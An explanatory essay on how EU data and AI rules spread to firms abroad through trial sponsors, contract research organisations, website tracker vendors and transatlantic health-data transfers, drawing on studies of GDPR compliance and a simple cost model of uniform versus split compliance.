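# How regional AI rules spread through multinational research supply chains

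## How a rule in one region reaches firms elsewhere

The Brussels Effect is the spread of European Union rules beyond the EU. In its de facto form, firms follow an EU rule in countries that do not legally require it. In its de jure form, other governments write similar rules into law. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named the effect in a 2012 article and published a shorter version of the article, *Exporting Standards*, in 2014. An older term, the California Effect, describes the same pattern among American states. California sets strict emission limits for cars, and carmakers are usually said to then build every car to those limits.

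Most writing on the subject concerns things people buy, such as chemicals, food and online services. The theory fits research less well. A study's sponsor, the company or institution that starts it, buys much of the work from other firms, often abroad, and the result is a body of evidence. The sponsor and all the firms it relies on make up a research supply chain. Organizations in these chains now use AI systems for some of the work, so rules on AI, personal data and the conduct of medical trials can all apply to the same contractor.

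### One trial, several countries

In an invented example, a company in Boston has a new heart drug and wants to sell it in the United States and the EU. As the sponsor, it answers to regulators for the trial. It hires a contract research organisation (CRO) in Hyderabad, a firm that runs all or part of a study for a fee, to manage the data and do the statistics. Six hospitals in Poland recruit and treat the patients, and nurses there type the results into software that the CRO rents from a vendor. The CRO also uses a general-purpose AI model, one that can do many tasks, to turn doctors' notes into draft reports of side effects. The model provider, the company that developed the model, does not know about the drug.

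Governments can attach a rule to four things in this chain. The first is the firm. Indian company law binds the CRO because the CRO is based in India. The second is a product sold in the territory, whether the drug or the vendor's software. The third is personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, protects the Polish patients' records, and its duties still apply when those records go to Hyderabad. The fourth is evidence. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Medicines Agency review the trial's results before the drug can be sold, and each sets conditions for relying on them.

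Rules on evidence reach any country where people produce it. The FDA has no general authority over a nurse in Kraków or a statistician in Hyderabad, but it controls whether a product can be sold in the United States, so it can set conditions on the evidence behind that product. Nobody can judge a table of results without knowing how people produced it, so the conditions cover whether patients consented, whether the database matches the hospital charts, and whether inspectors can visit. These conditions still apply if the sponsor moves the trial from Poland to Georgia.

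Bradford describes a parallel from aviation. The EU's emissions trading scheme required airlines to buy permits for every flight landing at or leaving a European airport, and the permits had to cover the whole journey. On a flight from San Francisco to London, only nine percent of the emissions fell in EU airspace. The airline owed permits for all of them. (The EU soon suspended the duty for flights to and from other continents, after foreign governments objected, so a condition of access can reach too far to survive politically.)

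### Five channels

A law can apply directly to foreign firms, which is called extraterritorial scope. The GDPR binds a company with no European office if the company offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also covers some foreign firms. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) noted that even the 2021 draft applied to the producer of an AI system whose output people use in the EU. The effect of such laws depends on enforcement, however, and a government can struggle to collect a fine from a firm that has no staff or assets on its territory. *Cost-Based California Effects* (Frankenreiter) makes this point about cross-border regulation in general.

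Data acceptance, a regulator's decision whether to rely on evidence from elsewhere, avoids that difficulty. It lets the regulator set conditions for work abroad and enforce them without a foreign court. The FDA, for instance, will consider a foreign trial that it did not authorise in advance if the trial followed Good Clinical Practice (GCP), the international ethical and quality standard for trials, and if the agency can check the data by inspection. If the regulator declines to rely on the data, the sponsor has paid for a trial it can't use.

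The sponsor therefore has a strong reason to control its suppliers, and it does so by contract. In contract flow-down, a regulated firm passes a duty on to the firms it pays. Sometimes the law requires this. Under the GDPR, a firm that hands personal data to a contractor must bind the contractor in writing, and the contractor must bind its own subcontractors to the same duties. In the example, the clauses run from Boston to Hyderabad and from there to the software vendor and the model provider. Control is probably weakest over the model provider. A CRO can negotiate with a small vendor, but a model provider with millions of customers is more likely to offer standard terms and leave the CRO to accept them or find another provider.

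The vendor may also build one product for all markets, though no law or contract requires it to. A hospital in Ohio then gets the same record-keeping functions as a hospital in Poland, which is an example of the de facto Brussels Effect.

The remaining channel is the de jure effect, in which other countries copy EU law. Siegmann and Anderljung divide it into four routes. A government may use the EU text as a blueprint because it seems well made. The EU may promote its approach in international bodies. Multinationals that already comply may lobby for the same rule at home, so that local rivals bear the same cost. Or the EU may make trade or some other benefit conditional on similar law. Bradford emphasizes the lobbying route most, but Siegmann and Anderljung could cite only one EU rule, a scheme for environmental auditing, for which researchers had demonstrated it.

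A study of spillover has to distinguish required compliance from voluntary adoption. When a contract research organization protects the records of patients in Poland as the GDPR requires, it is obeying a law or a contract. If it handles the records of patients in Ohio the same way, though nobody requires it to, the European rule has changed practice in a place where it has no legal force.

### When firms follow the strictest rule

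Bradford's theory is mainly about that last kind of case, and it has five conditions. First, the region needs a market large enough that leaving it would hurt firms. This depends on the region's share of each firm's own sales. Bradford notes that an EU directive on recycling scrapped cars had little effect on American carmakers, which sold almost no cars in Europe, but did affect Japanese and Korean makers, which sold many. Second, the region needs regulatory capacity, meaning officials who can write workable rules and punish firms that ignore them. Third, it needs a preference for strict rules, since a laxer rule gives firms no stricter standard to apply elsewhere. Fourth, the rule must fall on an inelastic target, one that won't move away to escape it, such as shoppers rather than capital, which can leave for another financial centre.

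The fifth condition is that the firm's conduct or production is non-divisible, meaning that the firm cannot easily follow different rules in different places. The obstacle may be legal. When the EU prohibited General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell in 2001, it ended the deal everywhere, although American authorities had cleared it, because two companies cannot merge in only one country. The obstacle may also be technical, as when a firm cannot separate European data from the rest, or economic, as when Dow Chemical announced that all its production would meet the EU's chemicals regulation, wherever it sold the chemicals. Other conduct is easy to divide. A company can give its German and American staff different holidays, and carmakers fit different technology to meet different emission standards.

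Inelasticity applies to the patients who will eventually buy the heart drug, who are as immobile as other consumers, but not to the trial. If Poland made trials much more expensive to run, the sponsor could use hospitals in another country and still sell the drug in Warsaw. But moving the trial would not avoid a condition on the evidence. Two rules with the same wording can therefore have opposite effects abroad, depending on whether they apply to the hospital or to the evidence submitted to the regulator.

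Siegmann and Anderljung, two researchers in Oxford, adapted this theory to AI while the AI Act was still a draft. They widened the first condition from market size to market structure, because a few multinationals can move to one standard together more easily than many local firms can. They considered inelasticity outside the region as well as inside it. If American customers would drop a product that compliance made slower or more expensive, the vendor has a reason to keep an older version for them. They also replaced non-divisibility, which sounds like a yes-or-no property, with a comparison of costs.

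For AI, much of the cost of offering two versions depends on when in development they diverge, which Siegmann and Anderljung call early or late forking. A rule about training data may force a provider to train two models, which is an expensive early fork. Late forks are cheap. For example, Tesla complied with a European rule on driver-assistance systems through a software update that reduced what its Autopilot could do in Europe and left cars elsewhere unchanged. A duty to tell people that they are talking to a chatbot requires one line on the screen, which a company can show only to European visitors.

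On this basis, they expected a de facto effect for some systems the draft classed as high-risk, including medical devices, and for duties such as risk management and record-keeping. They expected little effect for government uses, where suppliers tend to serve one country. They expected only a partial effect for general-purpose models, depending on whether compliance would require changes as early as training.

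Later writers are more skeptical of a Brussels effect for AI. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, argues that AI involves more uncertainty than privacy or hate speech did, that companies may want regulation because it makes customers trust them, and that a few giants may not come to dominate the market. Crum expects governments to borrow from one another, with the EU as one source among several. Mok, in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*, stresses that many countries now want models trained on their own languages and control over their own data. Customers who value regulated products give a firm a reason to apply the European standard everywhere. National models and data restrictions weaken that reason, since a provider that already maintains separate versions loses little by adding a European one. There are signs of both effects. *Is the EU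 AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, in The Brussels Times, reports that some American firms redesigned only their EU-facing services in response to EU digital rules. Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026) reports that 47% of the firms that cite the AI Act in their disclosures have their headquarters outside the EU, although a firm can cite a law without changing how it works.

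### The firm's choice as arithmetic

To compare the costs exactly, let P be the yearly profit a firm earns in the region before it spends anything on the new rule, and E the yearly cost of complying there. R is the extra cost of applying the rule in the firm's other markets. B is what the firm gains in those markets by doing so, for example from customers who take compliance as a sign of quality; it is negative if customers there like the product less. D is the cost of keeping two versions, including duplicate engineering and testing, separate paperwork, and a way to tell which customers must get which version.

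Leaving the region brings in nothing and costs nothing. Staying with two versions yields P − E − D. Staying with one standard everywhere yields P − E − (R − B). It follows that one standard beats splitting when

R − B < D,

and that staying beats leaving when

E + the smaller of (R − B) and D < P.

The figures below are inventions, in millions of euros a year, for three software vendors that serve clinical trials.

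| | P | E | R | B | D | Result with one standard | Result with two versions | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor 1 | 10 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 3 | One standard |
| Vendor 2 | 10 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | Split |
| Vendor 3 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 2 | −4 | −1 | Withdraw |

Vendor 1 has to rebuild the part of its database that records who changed which entry and when. Once it has done that for Europe, extending the new database to other regions costs much less than maintaining the old one alongside it. Vendor 2 has to have a trained person review every side-effect report that an AI model drafts. Spending on reviewers grows with the number of reports, so R is high, and the vendor can switch the review step off outside Europe. Vendor 3 has the same costs as Vendor 2 but earns less in Europe, and for that reason alone it withdraws from Europe instead of keeping the review step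 only there.

Siegmann and Anderljung point out that firms decide at the same time whether to stay in a market and how. If Vendor 1's European profit fell from 10 million to 5 million, for example, offering two versions would lose 2 million a year, but following one standard would still earn 1 million. A manager who assumed that Europe needs its own version would therefore leave a market where the firm could make a profit.

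The same inequality covers two different motives. If B is larger than R, the firm gains by extending the standard even when a second version would cost nothing. Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, mentions firms that could split their products but don't want to signal to other customers that Europeans get better care. If R is larger than B but the gap is smaller than D, the firm would rather use local standards and extends the foreign one only because maintaining two versions costs too much. Frankenreiter reserves the term "cost-based" for this second situation and argues that it raises a harder question of legitimacy, because a foreign rule may then displace an arrangement that both the firm and its local customers preferred. This kind of spillover is also more fragile, because it can stop if software makes versions cheaper to maintain and so lowers D.

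For the evidence in a drug application, D is very large, because keeping two versions of a trial means running it twice, with a second set of patients. A sponsor that wants approval in both the US and the EU will therefore nearly always run one trial that meets the stricter requirement on each point, even when the combined result is stricter than either regulator requires. Its suppliers need not apply the same standard to their other work. The CRO in Hyderabad, for example, can keep one set of procedures for this sponsor and another for a client that sells only in India.

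Real values for these symbols are hard to find. The European Commission estimated that its draft AI Act would add 6–10% to investment in developing a high-risk system, and called that a theoretical maximum; a study it had commissioned estimated up to 17%. Both are estimates of E. Neither can be used to estimate D, which usually determines whether a firm follows one standard or two. The calculation also assumes that a product that meets the region's rules meets everyone else's, so it fails where two governments make incompatible demands, because no single standard can satisfy both.

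People inside firms consider more than cost when deciding whether to apply a region's rules elsewhere. In an interview for NYU Law's *Catching Spills*, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler said that the best predictor of whether GDPR terms appeared in a firm's American privacy policy was a physical presence in the EU. She guesses that European colleagues and in-house lawyers persuade the American side that the rule matters.

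### Telling the responses apart

Two other responses matter in research besides uniform compliance, market splitting and withdrawal. A sponsor can move the work out of the region but keep selling there. A firm can also comply only on paper, by changing its policies, contracts or records but not the practice the rule was meant to change.

| Response | In the region | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform compliance | Practice changes | Practice changes too |
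| Market splitting | Practice changes | Practice stays as it was |
| Delay or withdrawal | The product arrives late or disappears | The product stays on sale |
| Relocation | The work shrinks, sales continue | The same work grows |
| Paper compliance | Documents change, practice does not | Documents may change too |

A firm saves money by complying only on paper when the cost of the documents, plus the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught, is less than E, the cost of real compliance. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the documents cost half a million euros, the penalty is 20 million and real compliance costs 3 million. At a 5% chance of getting caught, complying only on paper costs 1.5 million on average, but at 15% it costs 3.5 million, more than real compliance. Bradford's condition of regulatory capacity therefore matters first within Europe, because a firm that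 only pretends to comply there has no changed practice to export.

Researchers can detect delay and relocation from public launch dates and from the registries where sponsors list the countries of their trial sites. Relocation differs from withdrawal in that the drug still goes on sale in the region. The other responses are harder to tell apart because a researcher has to observe the practice itself, ideally by comparing the same vendor's software in a Polish and an American hospital. That means checking which functions are on, who reviews the AI-drafted reports, and whether the logs record anyone opening them. Inspectors can check this, but outsiders mostly can't and have to rely on published documents.

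Frankenreiter tracked the privacy policies of 693 websites and found that most American services gave EU customers more protection than American customers. *Filling the Void* (Marotta-Wurgler and Davis, 2024) found that 75% of the firms in its sample used the same policy for both groups. The samples and methods differ, but the results may also be compatible, since a single policy can reserve some rights for Europeans. Neither study shows what the firms did with the data, and their practices could have been more or less protective than their policies suggest.

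Even when a change is well observed, attributing it to a rule requires a comparison group of similar firms that the rule does not affect. Suppose the share of vendors that have a person check AI-drafted reports rises from 20% to 60% among those with European customers, and from 20% to 45% among those without. The rule's apparent effect is then 15 percentage points, since 25 points of the 40-point rise would probably have happened without it. But if vendors without European customers copied their rivals, or signed contracts with clauses derived from the European rule, the rule caused part of their 25-point rise too, and the estimate of 15 is too low. Firms with the fewest commercial ties to the region are the best comparison because they are least exposed to this spillover, but they tend to be the least similar in other ways.

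Something else may also have affected the exposed firms at the same time, such as a scandal, a new domestic law or a cheaper technology. The same problem arises when governments seem to copy one another, and Siegmann and Anderljung concede that it is hard to distinguish EU influence from two governments responding to the same need. Their chatbot example suggests one way to check. If chatbots across the United States start disclosing that they are machines, the cause could be the AI Act's disclosure duty, but it could also be a bot disclosure law that California passed in 2018. Siegmann and Anderljung describe that law as applying to sites with more than ten million American visitors a month. An increase only among sites above that threshold would suggest that the California law was the cause. The AI Act would be the better explanation if smaller sites with European customers also changed,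 and did so only once firms could see the European duty coming.

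## The GDPR and website technology vendors

A privacy policy states what a firm promises to do with data, but on the web an outsider can also observe part of what the firm does. Most commercial sites get their advertising, visitor statistics, videos and share buttons from outside vendors, and a visitor's browser fetches these directly from the vendors' servers. When someone opens a page on techcrunch.com, for example, their browser also contacts google-analytics.com. A researcher can automatically log every such request across a hundred thousand sites and repeat the visits two weeks later.

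Each request gives the vendor the visitor's IP address, which counts as personal data under the GDPR. Many vendors reply with a cookie, a small file that lets them recognise the same browser on another site. The log is therefore close to a list of the suppliers with which a site shares personal data. Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026) point out in *Global Web, Local Privacy?* that if no connection appears, the browser certainly sent the vendor nothing, but a vendor that receives a request may delete the data at once. The log also omits any data the site later passes on from its own server.

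The supply chain is shorter than in a clinical trial, but the regulated firm, here the website, must likewise make sure that its suppliers' data processing follows the GDPR. In 2018 and 2019, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a site can share responsibility with a vendor even if it has no control over what data the vendor receives. The 2019 case concerned a site that had embedded Facebook's Like button. When responsibility is shared, visitors can sue the site for damage caused by the vendor's violation, though this liability does not extend to regulators' fines, according to *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2020). A site can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for its own violations. A site that can't check what a vendor does with data can avoid the risk by deleting the few lines of code that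 connect it to the vendor.

### The first six months

Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, followed 110,706 websites from twelve months before the GDPR took effect on 25 May 2018 to six months after. Their data came from HTTPArchive, a public project that loads the home pages of about half a million sites roughly every two weeks. They sorted the sites by the firm's location, based on its headquarters or domain registration, and by the audience's location, based on the site's domain ending, language and traffic. The GDPR applies if either is in the EU. For about 62% of the sites, neither was, so a change among them would be spillover.

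For each group, Peukert and colleagues fitted one trend line to the months before the deadline and another to the months after, then measured the gap between the two lines at the deadline.

| Firm | Audience | Does the GDPR apply? | Change in outside domains contacted | Change in outside domains that set cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | EU | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| EU | Non-EU | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
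| Non-EU | EU | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Non-EU | Non-EU | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

The drop among sites beyond the law's reach is statistically clear but small. These sites contacted about 15 outside domains on average, so a 2.2% drop is about a third of a domain per site. The drop had also disappeared by mid-November 2018, when these sites were contacting more outside domains than just before the deadline. Their use of domains that set cookies had returned to its earlier level by October. Use of those domains then fell again in all four groups at about the time Apple and Mozilla restricted tracking cookies in their browsers.

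Peukert and colleagues had no clean comparison group, so they tested other explanations. Facebook's Cambridge Analytica scandal had broken in March 2018, but requests to Facebook's servers fell far more in late May than in March. Piracy sites, which operate in a legal grey area and have little reason to obey a privacy law, did not change significantly. The GDPR is therefore the likely cause. Whether the whole 2.2% was voluntary is less certain. In 2018 firms outside the EU often could not tell whether the law covered them, and the sorting method probably classed some English-language sites with a few European readers as not covered. Some of these sites' owners may have complied because they thought, perhaps rightly, that the law applied to them.

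After the GDPR, vendors also became more likely to disclose in their privacy policies that they collected and shared personal data, and to state how long they kept it. Websites seem to have responded to how vendors handled data. Among 3,993 vendors, those that had disclosed collecting personal data before the GDPR lost about 6% of their websites relative to the rest.

HTTPArchive's computers are in California, so these figures mostly reflect what an American visitor would have encountered. A second dataset, from a browser plugin, also showed declines for visitors in both the US and the EU. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, instead loaded sites as a visitor in France. They scanned more than 27,000 sites 14 times between 23 May and early December 2018, combining the 2,000 most popular sites in each EU country, in the US, in Canada and worldwide. The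 average number of vendors per site fell 15%, from 14.5 just before the deadline to 12.4 a week later. Three-quarters of that drop came within a few days of the deadline. By the end of the year, the average had returned to its pre-deadline level.

The sites re-established only a third of the ties they had cut in the first week, and most of the later growth came from ties to vendors they had not used before. Advertising vendors, which regulators criticised most, lost 24% of their ties in the first week and were still 6% down in December, while hosting vendors ended the year 5% up.

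The rebound was clearest on European sites. In *The Impact of the GDPR on Content Providers*, Lefrere, Warberg and colleagues (2022) tracked 909 American and European news and media sites from April 2018 to November 2019, loading each from both France and the US. European sites cut third-party cookies (those set by outside vendors) at first, but began adding them back about three months later, until European visitors received as many as before the GDPR. American sites made a sharper cut for European visitors and kept it, while the number American visitors received stayed fairly stable.

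Lefrere and colleagues explain this by how much each site stood to lose. The American news sites that stopped tracking Europeans drew about 4% of their traffic from the EU, so they gave up little revenue. European publishers relied on those visitors and found ways to keep tracking them. Johnson and colleagues saw a similar pattern across all kinds of sites, with those that had a small share of EU visitors cutting about twice as many vendors as those with a large share. They suspect this is because fines can reach 4% of worldwide revenue, which is a large risk to take for a few European visitors.

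### Different versions for different visitors

Three months after the deadline, Johnson and colleagues also loaded their sites once from an American address. American visitors encountered 1.37 more vendors per site than French visitors, and 3.57 more on sites with mostly non-European traffic. They concluded that any spillover to American visitors had disappeared by then. They had no American scan from before the deadline, so part of the gap could have existed before then. The news-site data make that less likely, because European and American visitors received similar numbers of third-party cookies before the GDPR.

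By 2025 the gap on popular sites was wide. In January of that year Yu and colleagues loaded the same 525 globally popular sites from rented servers in ten countries, and compared the 420 that loaded successfully in all of them. A site made 4.8 tracker connections on average when they visited it from Germany or Spain, and 9.7 from the other eight countries. Germany had the lowest average, at 4.2, and California the highest, at 11.7. (Google, whose trackers were among the most common, funded the research.)

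Cookie banners followed a similar pattern. Of the 420 sites, 119 (28%) showed a banner in all ten countries, 97 showed none anywhere, and 68 showed one only in Germany and Spain. Yu and colleagues interpret the 28% as a moderate Brussels Effect, but conclude that EU law works mainly as a "Brussels shield" for people in the EU. The 28% may overstate the effect, because almost every country in the study requires some kind of notice, so a worldwide banner could have other causes. A site can also show everyone the same banner while tracking them differently.

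Some firms switch off protections they have already built. *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025) compares what sites show to European and American visitors. Of the 115 sites that showed a banner only to Europeans, 64 had a fully compliant one. Frankenreiter had found market splitting in privacy policies, where most American services reserved better terms for EU customers. The banner comparison confirms that sites also treat the two groups differently in practice.

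The size of the gap, however, depends on how the visitor responds to the consent banner. The crawler in the ten-country study never clicked on one. Under EU law an ignored banner means no consent, whereas in California tracking may continue until the visitor opts out. Yu and colleagues clicked on the banners themselves on 36 of the sites, and found that ignoring the banner in Germany led to 48.5% fewer tracker connections than accepting it. A European who habitually clicks "accept" therefore gets much less protection than the averages suggest. Yu and colleagues also caution that they found a correlation between a country's law and tracking, but could not establish that the law was the cause.

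### How far the findings conflict

Most of the apparent conflict comes from differences in when researchers looked and where their visitors appeared to be. The spillover that Peukert and colleagues found was small and lasted a few months, so an American scan in August 2018 could easily have missed it. The rebound in France doesn't contradict the 2025 gap either, because Johnson and colleagues followed one kind of visitor over time, while Yu and colleagues compared visitors in different places at one time. Vendor use had been growing by about 6% a year before the GDPR, so the number of vendors a French visitor encountered could return to its old level while the number for an American visitor reached a new high.

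Peukert and colleagues found a lasting reduction in third-party cookies on sites that the law covered, while Johnson and colleagues saw cookies recover along with everything else they measured. The samples may explain the difference. The median site ranked about 159,000th in the world by popularity in the first study and about 58,000th in the second, and operators of smaller sites may have stayed cautious for longer, though nobody has tested this directly.

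The studies also disagree about who made the cuts. Peukert and colleagues attribute most of the change to less popular sites, whereas Johnson and colleagues found larger cuts on popular ones. Part of the disagreement arises because popular sites use more vendors, and Johnson's team counted vendors while Peukert's team measured percentages. Large sites can also better afford software that treats visitors differently by country. A crawler in California would miss cuts that such software applied only to Europeans, and would mostly register smaller sites that changed their pages for everyone. If so, spillover was strongest among firms that found a second version too expensive, as we would expect from the cost comparison in the previous section.

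### The vendor's place in the chain

The market for website technology vendors became more concentrated after the GDPR deadline. Johnson and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all vendors' percentage market shares, which runs from near zero to 10,000 for a monopoly. In the week after the deadline, the index rose 17%, from 146 to 171, and among advertising vendors it rose 25%. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a rival, and dropped one of the two, kept Google 98.9% of the time. Google also lost customers, with the share of sites using Google Analytics falling from 78% to 72%, but its rivals lost proportionally more.

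By December 2018 most of the increase in concentration had disappeared, except in advertising, where the index was still 6% above its starting level. Peukert and colleagues found a smaller shift. Google's share of all vendor connections rose by 0.3 percentage points from 29.7%, and its share in visitor analytics rose by 1.4 points from about 39%. Their concentration index rose by 1.7%. The two indexes are not directly comparable because Peukert and colleagues treated all of Google's services as one firm, while Johnson and colleagues counted them separately.

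In 2018, vendor concentration rose by 16.5% on websites without consent software and by 19.8% on websites with it, so the websites' own choice of vendors must explain most of the increase. Websites may have judged that large vendors had better products or could deal with regulators more easily. The increase does not seem to have come from consent requests favouring companies that users already knew, as one theory had predicted.

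Neither Google nor Facebook joined the advertising industry's shared system for passing on visitors' consent in 2018, so websites had to send each of them a separate signal. Websites mostly kept using both anyway, so they certainly did not choose these companies for being accommodating. Google and Facebook were in a similar position to the large AI model provider in the trial example, whose terms a contract research organisation mostly has to accept.

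The way vendors receive data also helps explain why so little of the change spread. A vendor receives data only if the website's code tells the browser to contact it, and that code can be set to do so for some visitors and not others. Few vendors left Europe in response to the GDPR. The largest one to disappear from sites with mostly European traffic had served only 101 of them, about half a percent. For most vendors, then, the immediate effect of the GDPR was lost business. They did not have to rebuild products they also sold elsewhere, and they could keep serving the same sites' American visitors.

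Some vendors make it easier for sites to show different versions in different regions. In the 2025 crawl, nearly a quarter of the page loads contacted a location-lookup address belonging to OneTrust, a company that sells consent software. A site owner who rents such a tool can show a consent banner in Madrid and none in Sydney without writing the code. The vendor can spread the cost of maintaining the different versions over thousands of customers.

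### What weak enforcement explains

In 2018, websites had little evidence that anyone would punish them for keeping their vendors. Regulators published critical reports, but according to Johnson and colleagues, none penalised a site over its cookies until December 2020, when the French authority CNIL fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million. In one survey, 21 of 30 national data protection authorities said they lacked enough money, staff or technology. Many sites complied largely in appearance, putting up a notice but contacting vendors and loading cookies before the visitor had answered it.

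This explanation fits the timing of the rebound, but Johnson and colleagues offer it only as speculation because they could not observe what firms expected regulators to do. They estimated that sites feeling free to add vendors again after installing consent software may have contributed, but accounted for only 1.4% of the rebound. Continued growth in vendor use at its earlier rate would account for about a fifth. Weak enforcement could plausibly explain much of the rest.

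Later events also link privacy rules to lower vendor use and higher concentration. In the summer and autumn of 2020, the advertising industry introduced a stricter version of its consent system, and many websites had to review their vendors one by one. The average number of vendors fell by 7% in under three months. CNIL then announced that it would enforce its cookie rules from 1 April 2021. Within a four-week window around that date, the average fell by another 0.44 vendors, from 12.3. Concentration rose on both occasions, as it had in 2018. Vendor use was already declining for part of this period, so the rules may not account for all of the decline, but much of the second fall came in the week around CNIL's deadline.

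Comparisons between countries suggest the same. Brazil, India, Singapore, South Africa and South Korea all require visitors to opt in to tracking, as the EU does, but their regulators have done much less to enforce this requirement on websites. In the crawl by Yu and colleagues, popular global sites made more tracker connections in all five countries than in Germany or Spain. Among South Korea's own popular sites, 76% contacted at least one tracker and only 1.8% showed a banner. By March 2026, EU regulators had issued 833 fines, totalling about €3 billion, for processing data without a sufficient legal basis.

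Stronger enforcement gives a firm a reason to change what it does for Europeans but not for anyone else, and it may even reduce spillover. In May 2018 many foreign sites did not know whether the GDPR covered them, so the safe response was to cut vendors for all visitors. In November 2018 the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national authorities, clarified what it means for a foreign site to target people in the EU. Once firms knew more precisely whom the law protected, they could limit their compliance to those people.

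## The GDPR and cross-border health research

Health researchers can't cut off their partners as easily as a website can stop sending data to an advertising vendor. A sponsor in Boston testing a drug on patients in Poland needs their results to learn whether it works, and few countries have enough patients with a rare cancer to study it alone. If the GDPR makes it hard to send the records abroad, researchers have to find a contract that allows the transfer or leave the European patients out.

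The hospital usually replaces each name in the records with a code and stores the key that matches codes to people separately. The GDPR calls this pseudonymisation, and people who run trials call the result key-coded data. The regulation would not apply if researchers made the data anonymous, so that nobody could trace them back to a person. *International Sharing of Personal Health Data for Research* (2021), by the European academy networks ALLEA, EASAC and FEAM, explains why this is rarely possible. A genome sequence is unique to one person, and other health data lose much of their value once researchers have removed enough detail to prevent anyone from being identified.

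### Who has to sign what

Article 3 of the GDPR binds the Polish hospitals because they are established in the EU. It can also bind the sponsor in Boston, because it covers foreign organisations that monitor people in the EU, and a trial that follows patients for months looks a lot like monitoring. Regulators do not entirely agree that it is. Privacy lawyers polled data protection authorities in 34 jurisdictions of the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, for IAPP's *How does GDPR apply to clinical trial sponsors outside EEA?* Sixteen confirmed that the GDPR applies to a sponsor outside the EEA, and eight said it depends on the facts of each trial.

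The GDPR assigns duties by role. The controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor uses them on the controller's behalf. A sponsor writes the protocol, the plan that sets whom to enrol and what to measure, so it is usually a controller even if it never receives patients' data directly, according to The DPO Centre, a data protection consultancy. Some foreign sponsors have argued instead that the law can't apply to them because they see only coded data. A contract research organisation (CRO) that follows the sponsor's instructions is usually a processor, and so are the software vendor and the model provider that the CRO hires.

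Article 28 requires a written contract in which the CRO promises to use the data only on the sponsor's documented instructions, to keep the data secure and confidential, and to help the sponsor when patients exercise their rights or when data leak. The CRO must also agree to let the sponsor audit its compliance and to delete or return the data when its work ends.

The CRO needs the sponsor's written authorisation before it sends doctors' notes to a general-purpose model. The sponsor can give this in general terms, but the CRO must then announce each new subcontractor so that the sponsor can object. If the model provider breaches the duties the CRO passed on to it, the CRO remains liable to the sponsor. A CRO that accepts a large provider's standard terms therefore carries the risk if those terms offer less protection than its contract with the sponsor requires.

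### Getting the data out of Europe

Transferring data out of the EEA requires a legal ground in addition to these contracts. The simplest is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission recognises that a country protects personal data well enough. Without one, the exporter needs a safeguard, most often the Commission's standard contractual clauses, which the two parties sign and cannot amend. If no safeguard is available, the law allows a few exceptions, which regulators interpret narrowly. The same rules apply when a researcher in Maryland logs in to read data that stay on a server in Oslo.

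In July 2020 the Court of Justice struck down the Privacy Shield, an adequacy decision for American companies that signed up to a set of privacy principles, because US surveillance law gave Europeans too little protection. The ruling, known as *Schrems II*, left the standard clauses in force, but as *Demystifying Schrems II for the cross-border transfer of clinical research data* explains, exporters now had to ensure that the data received protection "essentially equivalent" to Europe's. A cancer registry that wants to share data with an American university must therefore assess American surveillance law, and add measures such as encryption if the clauses alone are not enough.

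The Commission adopted a replacement, the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, in July 2023. The EU's General Court dismissed a challenge to it in September 2025, and the challenger appealed to the Court of Justice. Only organisations under the authority of the US Federal Trade Commission or Department of Transportation can join, so a drug company usually can but a federal agency cannot.

### The studies that stalled

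Under the standard clauses, a recipient accepts that people in Europe can take it to court over misuse of their data. But the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds and carries out much of the world's medical research, is a federal agency with sovereign immunity, meaning that nobody can sue it unless the government has agreed to this by law. *Remove obstacles to sharing health data with researchers* (Bentzen, Castro and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the alternatives to the clauses and found none that worked for regular transfers to the NIH.

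| Legal ground | Obstacle for the NIH in 2021 |
|---|---|
| Adequacy decision | None covered the United States |
| Standard contractual clauses | Conflict with federal law, even after the Commission revised them that year |
| Agreement between public bodies | European guidelines demanded terms that conflict with federal law |
| Approved code of conduct or tailor-made contract with a private party | No European guidelines yet, and slow approval |
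| Patient's explicit consent | Only for exceptional transfers, and patients can withdraw it |
| Public interest | Only for exceptional transfers, such as the first exchange of data in a pandemic |

Consent poses a further problem for biobanks, which store samples and data for later research. *Disruptive and avoidable* notes that a biobank often has no direct contact with the people whose data it holds, so it cannot ask for their consent.

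Bentzen and colleagues report that the legal problems had suspended or delayed at least 40 studies of cancer risk factors. Denmark's Statens Serum Institut halted transfers to the NIH in a long-running collaboration on diabetes. The US National Cancer Institute coordinates a consortium of more than 60 large cohorts, which are groups of people that researchers follow for years to track their health. Much of the European contribution to the consortium had stopped. Francis Collins, then director of the NIH, told advisers that nothing was happening in the agency's collaborations in Helsinki, according to Times Higher Education's *US researchers see EU privacy rules as brake on collaboration*.

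In 2019 the NIH had an estimated 5,000 collaborative projects with EEA countries. ALLEA, EASAC and FEAM call these projects "affected" in the summary of their report, but acknowledge in a later chapter that nobody knew what proportion involved sharing data, though it was probably high. pharmaphorum's *GDPR represents an “urgent threat” to the EU’s research leadership role* then reported that GDPR rules had "thwarted" more than 5,000 studies. The figure is better understood as an upper limit on how many NIH projects the problem could have affected.

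Even the count of 40 includes both studies that stopped and studies that ran late. It also comes from people campaigning to change the rules, some of whom had worked on the academies' report. Still, the examples include named institutions and a specific legal conflict. That conflict probably continued after these counts were made, because the 2023 framework does not cover the NIH.

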